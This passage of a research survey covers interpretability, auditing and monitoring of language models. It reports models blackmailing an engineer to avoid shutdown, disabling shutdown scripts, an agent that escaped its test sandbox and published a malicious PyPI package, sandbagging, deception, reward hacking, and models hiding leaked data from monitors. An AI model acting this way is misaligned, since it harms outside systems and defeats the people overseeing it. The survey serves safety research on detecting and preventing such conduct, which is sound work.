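Inoculation prompting resembles preventive steering, but it changes the training text. Tan and colleagues add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out afterwards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

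Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait in the data less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. This would also explain why training on requests for insecure code causes less misalignment when the user says the code is for teaching.

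This explanation treats the model as a black box, but it makes testable predictions. One was that an instruction closely resembling a successful one, but leaving out the coding errors, should not work, and it didn't. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. As predicted, "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a purely behavioural way to predict which instruction will protect the model, which is to choose the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour before training.

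This protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still trigger misaligned answers from an inoculated model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing the task properly. It also cites a finding that sentences resembling the inoculation can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to reduce the range of triggers by adding clean examples under other instructions, including some that ask for the opposite behaviour.

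Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same model. One was to mix harmless examples into the training data, amounting to 5% of the original set. They chose examples that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did, using the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε).

L is the average loss per token on the example's answer, and the small constant ε stops very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one scores about 0.5. The researchers also removed refusals because they tended to make the trained model incoherent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after each kind of fine-tuning.

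| Defence | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Evil persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The persona vector reduced misalignment by 97% on average, and the selected examples reduced it by 94%. Each figure comes from a single run, so this difference means little. Inoculation did much worse on this model but was effective on a larger one with 32 billion parameters.

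The persona vector did badly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. On school maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%, while with inoculation it still reached 91%. Kaczér and colleagues judge the selected examples the best defence overall. Choosing these examples requires the probabilities that models assign to text, but not the models' activations.

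Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps cut them to 0.5%. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

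### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to fix a failure in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. It misbehaved in one of these ways 22% of the time on average.

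Training the model first on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These look quite different from the test, where the model itself must act, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than either model trained on test-like scenarios. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

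Training a model on cases like those in a test can therefore make the test less useful, because the score improves more than the model's general behaviour does. The evidence for this is behavioural, and so is most of the evidence for why the model failed. Kutasov and colleagues think its safety training had too few examples of models using tools, so it fell back on patterns from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AI. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which supports this explanation. In another experiment, training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

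Kutasov and colleagues found these results by trying many datasets and using tests that differed from the training data, rather than by predicting them from a theory of training. Several of the results surprised them, and they acknowledge that they lack complete mechanistic explanations for some. Their success with advice may not be typical. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He says one reason to do interpretability research is to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

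### Predicting which features will steer a model

A feature's name can be a poor guide to what it does. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features in an Anthropic model that both responded to "green" and raised the scores of words for green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

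Of the two features, the one that mattered fed into later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for writing colours as computer codes, so the researchers predicted that suppressing it would change the model's answer about the code for green. When they suppressed it, the answer changed to the code for blue.

They then built ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to do this. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promoted improved it to 0.355. Downstream connections therefore help, but ten groups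 is a small test and the predictions were still often wrong.

The same method picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 as the one linked to acting on desperation, not just discussing it. Adding that feature made the model commit blackmail in a test where it normally refuses, and adding the others did not. An auditor could use this to decide which features to watch. But the method predicted the effects of interventions on a finished model, which does not show whether further training would strengthen the feature.

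### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

So far, researchers have mainly used models' internals to explain the effects of training after behavioural experiments found them. The persona account makes emergent misalignment much less mysterious, and it led to an effective defence. But researchers had to see the misalignment before they knew which features to look for, and methods that don't use activations now prevent it about as well.

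Biderman and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting the result of training, correcting training while it is under way, and designing training to give a chosen result. They argue that most mechanistic interpretability still describes finished models. The most dependable forecasts of training results come from scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the computing power used to train it, without examining its mechanisms. Scaling laws do not predict specific behaviours, such as whether a model will blackmail anyone.

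Screening data with persona vectors comes closest to predicting from a model's internals what it will learn, because a developer can do it before any weights change. The method would be more convincing if it worked on data whose effects nobody yet knew. Before 2025, few people would have thought to ask whether training on insecure code or a taste for bad recorder music could make a model malicious. A good test would include many datasets of that kind, most of them harmless, and compare predictions from the vectors with those of a model given only the text.

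## Does access to the inside help auditors find hidden problems?

Auditors look for flaws that nobody has described to them, so it is hard to tell how good an audit was. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a specific flaw. The auditors don't know what the flaw is, but the researchers do and can score their answers. If only some of the auditors can see the model's internals, comparing their scores also suggests how much that access helps.

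### A planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models often learn partly from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted.

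Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success is not clear evidence that white-box access helps. The training data contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, and anyone who found them would have had a strong lead without examining any activations. Separating the two advantages would have required one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the data but not the weights.

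A later experiment partly fills this gap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations were better at finding the cause of its behaviour than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, which the researchers had not used to train the autoencoder either. Access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes make up for missing training data. This would be most useful to outside auditors of open models, who can download the weights but rarely see the training data.

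Auditors inside a company can use a model's internals to decide which training data to inspect. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka mentioned in the prompt with champagne. The descriptions led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Once the researchers had found these mismatched pairs, they no longer had to rely on the descriptions being correct.

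Details in these descriptions can be false, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

### Which tools help an AI auditor most?

Testing a method on one model organism can't show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. None reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers also built an AI agent to investigate the models, and varied the tools it could use.

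The most effective tools were black-box and used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. This makes sense for behaviours like these. A model that opposes AI regulation is likely to show it in some conversation about technology policy, even if it denies having an opinion, so the auditor mainly needs to cover enough subjects.

Access to internals helped much more in a set of audits using individual neurons, described by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Shone and Dunlap used 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a finished model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had hidden behaviours and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, making 174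 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| The same, plus steering along the direction that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| The same, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

The auditor with neuron readings did better than an auditor without them on 31 of the 68 adapters and worse on one. One hidden behaviour was to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

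Steering accounted for 21 of the 35 points of improvement. The auditor pushes the model further the way fine-tuning already pushed it and reads the output, which does not require knowing what a direction or a neuron means. The neuron readings added the other 14 points and depend on interpretation, because the auditor has to know what each neuron responds to and which words it promotes. Shone and Dunlap think the readings help because fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons that already had a function, so descriptions of those neurons from the original model should still apply.

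Both white-box tools benefit from comparing the adapted model with the original, which removes everything the two have in common. This comparison can't help an auditor who has only the finished model or is looking for a flaw that was already in the original. The auditor in the test also had an advantage because most of the models contained something to find. A second copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the auditor's answers against descriptions of the training, and no such descriptions would exist for a real flaw.

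The two studies' results probably differ partly because the studies planted different behaviours. Varied prompts are a good way to find a political opinion, but they will find a behaviour that depends on the year 2027 only if one of them mentions that year. A direct comparison would test neuron readings and AuditBench's prompt-writing tools on the same models, including some with narrow triggers.

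### Reading a secret the model won't tell

In other experiments, researchers give the model a fact to conceal. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to play a version of Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word but never say it. One model's word was "smile". When the researchers applied the logit lens to each layer as the model gave a hint, the probability of "smile" rose sharply at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

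In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the researchers gave an auditor model information from inside the model that was keeping a secret. The auditor guessed secrets more often with this information than with the conversation alone. A plain list of words from the activations helped it more than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did. But black-box methods, which changed how the researchers prompted the secret-keeping model, were more successful than either.

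White-box methods did worse because a model can refuse a question without representing the answer internally. A Taboo model asked for its secret word, such as "smile", can give a stock refusal, and the word may not appear anywhere in its activations. But it has to represent the word to give a hint. An auditor with white-box access therefore still has to choose prompts that bring the information into the activations.

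The ranking also depended on how the researchers had made the model. One way of training the Taboo models biased their activations towards the secret word, which made white-box methods unrealistically effective. Training also mattered in AuditBench, where models were easier to audit if they had learned their behaviour from documents describing it rather than from examples of it, and harder to audit if they had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. Flaws that arise by accident may not resemble the ones researchers train into model organisms, so a method's score on model organisms is only a rough guide to how well it would find accidental ones.

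### Knowledge that seems to be gone

Unlearning is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually check whether it worked by giving the model an exam. WMDP-cyber, for example, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on computer security, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. After unlearning, some of the models that Shone and Dunlap studied scored close to that.

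They then changed the scoring to compare the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter from A to D. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. These 14 models still had much of the knowledge but had largely lost the ability to choose the right letter.

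This test is behavioural because it needs only the model's output probabilities, and other behavioural tests have given similar results. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but still reveal it when researchers change the questions or prompt it strategically.

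Access to the internals added an explanation of how the unlearning methods hide knowledge. Some train the model to treat text about computer security as a trigger that disrupts the computation from then on. The methods that looked most successful in the ordinary exam seem to work like this. Others let the model compute the answer as before, then suppress it in the last few layers by strengthening a group of neurons that are active on all text. The increase is 3 to 50 times, or hundreds of times in one case.

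The researchers tested these accounts by intervening in the models. In several models, they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. In models made with two other methods, they removed one direction that unlearning had added to the activations on security questions. The right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of the questions, up from 32–47%. The second result is better evidence that the unlearned models still contained the answers, because removing a direction adds nothing that could supply them. Restored neurons come from the original model and could carry part of the answer.

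The behavioural tests were enough for a developer who only wanted to know whether to trust the exam. The internal account is more useful for building a better unlearning method, because it shows that a stronger trigger can lower the exam score. Choosing methods by that score may therefore favour the ones that hide knowledge best.

### A model that recognises the test

Behavioural audits have a more basic problem if the model can tell that it is being audited. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Some of this was visible without white-box access, because the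 model sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, and subtracted it while the model took the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The method was fairly crude, but Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex techniques. To suppress this internal signal, the team didn't need a mechanistic explanation of how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its choices.

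The subtraction itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, because any large change to a model's activations can make it behave oddly. Grant and colleagues showed how easily interventions push activations outside their normal range. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If these raised the misbehaviour rate from 0% to, say, 3%, only about 5 of the 8 percentage points would need another explanation.

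Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off planted triggers in 16 small models by steering them along a direction that was supposed to separate triggered behaviour from normal behaviour. This worked no better than steering along random directions. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a steered model that passes such a benchmark may still write worse answers than before.

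Random directions can't rule out the possibility that the subtracted direction represents more than one thing. Tests of alignment often put a model in a dramatic situation with an obvious temptation. If researchers find the direction by comparing such scenarios with everyday conversations, it may partly represent "this is an ethical dilemma". Subtracting it would then make the model less attentive to ethics as well as less suspicious that it is being tested, and the reduced attention to ethics could by itself cause misbehaviour. Researchers need to compare scenarios that pose equally difficult ethical dilemmas and differ only in how realistic they are.

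Testers can also rule out steering as a cause of worse behaviour by changing the scenario instead of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. The signs were more common in test transcripts than in real conversations, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The researchers can't check these readings against what the model believed, since nobody can observe that. But a tester could keep rewriting a scenario until the signs fade and then see whether the model behaves worse.

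The 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, and part of it may come from the intervention. Even so, the 0% was not good evidence of alignment once it was clear that the model recognised the tests. The experiment gave some idea of how much misbehaviour the tests might have missed, which the original scores could not.

### Rewording the instructions

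White-box access isn't always the quickest way to explain a worrying result. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models resisted being shut down. The models were working through short maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next one would shut down their computer. In some runs, they disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

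Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, investigated the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, in which the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the maths problems it had been assigned. They then changed the prompt to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, and the model stopped interfering with the script.

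Interpretability researchers had full access to Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals, but they tested why it resisted by changing the prompt, without using that access. This experiment on the model's input gave causal evidence for a simple explanation, which was that the instructions had been unclear. A model strongly motivated to preserve itself should have kept resisting after the instructions became clear. The result doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such motive, since a weak one might give way to a clear instruction.

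Reading the model's written reasoning worked because the reason it gave predicted its behaviour. In a more serious case the following year, the written reasoning misled investigators.

### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

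The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the likely explanation for the attacks. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

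Lindsey says his team recently changed its priorities partly because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But in this case, most of the evidence came from outside the network. Investigators took the results that Claude Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgement for about 1% of its actions. In context, the model explained away evidence that it could recognise when shown each result alone.

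They also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. When they asked in a private note that the operators would not read, the rate of acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%.

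In the most informative experiments, investigators replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the plan, they added details that made the internet look real. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the permitted systems about 45% of the time with or without these details. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. The model's statements about the simulation therefore had little to do with its actions, unless the evidence left no room for doubt.

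The internal evidence concerned whether the model had unwritten doubts when it called its environment simulated. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Natural language autoencoders gave a similar result. The model referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real.

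Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of hidden doubt. The 3.4-point difference is small, and how much the 19% means depends on how often the autoencoders would misclassify a simulated environment as real. The investigators put the most trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

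They also searched the descriptions for signs that the model was rationalising, or looking for reasons to continue. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the description may only have summarised the text.

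The investigators had a better comparison for an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. This model said in 210 answers that it would not attack real targets but then carried on with its task, and the investigators found the rationalisation signal in ten of them. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the autoencoder produces such descriptions regardless of what the model is doing, although ten answers are too few to show how often the model was rationalising.

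## Does watching activations beat reading what a model writes?

A monitor has to judge each request or action while the model is in use and raise an alarm if something looks wrong, whereas investigators can replay a transcript repeatedly after an incident. An action monitor reads the request, the model's answers and any actions it takes, such as running a command. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's written reasoning, often together with its actions. Both are usually language models with instructions about what to look for, and both need only black-box access. An activation monitor reads activations, the numbers computed inside the network, usually with a probe.

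The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from evidence like this, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches for something that happens once in 10,000 interactions. It catches 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other interactions. A million interactions will include 100 real cases, and the monitor will catch 99 of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900 interactions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, will be correct.

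In general, if the event has rate r, the monitor has sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

When the base rate r is tiny, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the sensitivity s. If r is 1 in 10,000, raising s from 99% to 100% would add one correct alarm per million interactions. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms per million, and about half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

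Rates this low are realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra redid part of 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have added about 540 flags for people to check. AUC-ROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare the event is.

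### How a linear probe scores a text

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To score a whole text of n tokens, it averages these sums:

score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b

Here x_j is the activation at token j in one chosen layer, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A standard function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that value is above a threshold.

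Suppose activations had only three numbers and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5. A token with the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) would contribute 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. If the average over the text were also 3 and b were −1, the score would be 2, which the function turns into 0.88. The monitor would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Developers find w and b by training on examples that people have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless, without changing the network itself. They then choose the threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms.

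The probe needs little extra computation because the network already produces the activations when it generates its answer. In a model with 8 billion weights and activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per token, while having a second model of the same size read the text would add about 8 billion.

### Planted triggers and deception

An early success involved "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although they used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, the probe separated the prompts on which the model would misbehave from the others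 with an AUC-ROC above 0.99.

Unlike a tester, a monitor doesn't have to guess such a trigger in advance, because it only has to react when the trigger appears. But as with other planted flaws, the training may have made this one unusually easy to read from the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a less artificial case in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples, such as statements Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made when told to be honest or dishonest, then tested them in quite different situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUC-ROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

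The probe transfers well to new settings, but it performs almost exactly like the monitor in the worked example. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of its alarms would be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

Companies are also building probes for reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. The title goes beyond this evidence, since a signal that accompanies cheating doesn't by itself show that the model represents its behaviour as cheating.

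### Probes for Gemini

The most detailed results on how probes handle unfamiliar inputs come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They monitored users' requests rather than the model's own conduct, but the probes and the language models judged the same prompts, so the two methods can be compared directly.

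They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were an average of more than 900,000 tokens long. Each test prompt contained a harmful request added to ordinary code. The linear probe missed 99% of these attacks because it averages over all the tokens, which dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that each contribute 5, and harmless tokens each contribute −1. The attack alone averages 5, but a prompt that also contains 980 harmless tokens averages −0.88.

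Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that passes each activation through a small network, scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. In the example, the highest score would still be 5. The table compares this "best-stretch" probe with the linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text.

| Test | Linear probe | Best-stretch probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
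|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms on long texts, because they give harmless passages more chances to score highly. One design that kept the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

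Kramár and colleagues combined all the test results into one error rate that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. The error rate was 2.64% for the best-stretch probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with wide margins of uncertainty. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but Gemini did clearly better on attacks spread over several messages or disguised as stories, where a monitor has to follow what the text means and not just recognise a suspicious passage.

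If attacks were rare, most alarms from either monitor would be false. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, about 1.3% of the probe's alarms and about 3% of the language model's would be correct.

### Do interpretable features make better probes?

A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, even one that people can't interpret. Sparse autoencoders are meant to split activations into features that match recognisable concepts. If they succeed, a probe built on a few of those features might need less training data and work better on new inputs.

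Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test inputs that differ from the training inputs. Probes on autoencoder features did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods to choose from did not consistently improve the results. The features also helped reveal mistakes in the datasets, but so did simpler methods.

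Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). A linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful intent in prompts nearly perfectly, even in kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did noticeably worse on the new kinds. One likely reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the signal.

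An internal signal can therefore be useful without a mechanistic explanation. In these tests, the extra step of finding interpretable features did not improve the monitor and sometimes made it worse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as probing and reading the chain of thought, and to try more complex ones only when those fail.

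These results apply to detecting what developers can already describe and illustrate. A probe needs labelled examples, or at least a question that picks out the right contrast. Auditors looking for an unknown flaw have neither, which may be why neuron descriptions helped them even though autoencoder features did little to improve probes.

### What written reasoning can reveal

Reading a model's chain of thought has some of the advantages of watching its activations, without requiring white-box access. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper from researchers at several AI laboratories, explains why. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding their final answers, and usually don't grade the reasoning. Training therefore shapes the reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on the answer, much as it shapes activations. A model that has learned never to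 state a bad intention in its answers may still state one in its reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning matters most when its actions look innocent. An action monitor can detect a model deleting a database. But if a model deliberately gets safety test questions wrong, which researchers call sandbagging, its answers may look just like those of a model that doesn't know the right ones. Reasoning about which questions to fail would distinguish the two.

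OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests across 24 environments to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. In some, the testers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint to an exam question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor should be able to tell that from the reasoning. In other tests, the monitor must identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or determine whether the model cheated on a coding task.

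OpenAI's main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. In general, monitors given the reasoning did much better in these tests than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

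### Less to read

The newest models make this kind of monitoring harder. OpenAI found that monitors reading only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did worse than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did worse too. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and more often writes little or nothing before acting. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, but in two environments it remained even for long reasoning. In those environments, the testers' change to the input had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change.

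Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only partly good news. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but in one test Astra was easier to catch because it hid information badly. Both models had instructions to leak confidential figures secretly. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuously encoded comments.

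Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When it was asked a history question and told to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the written text can have played little part in finding it.

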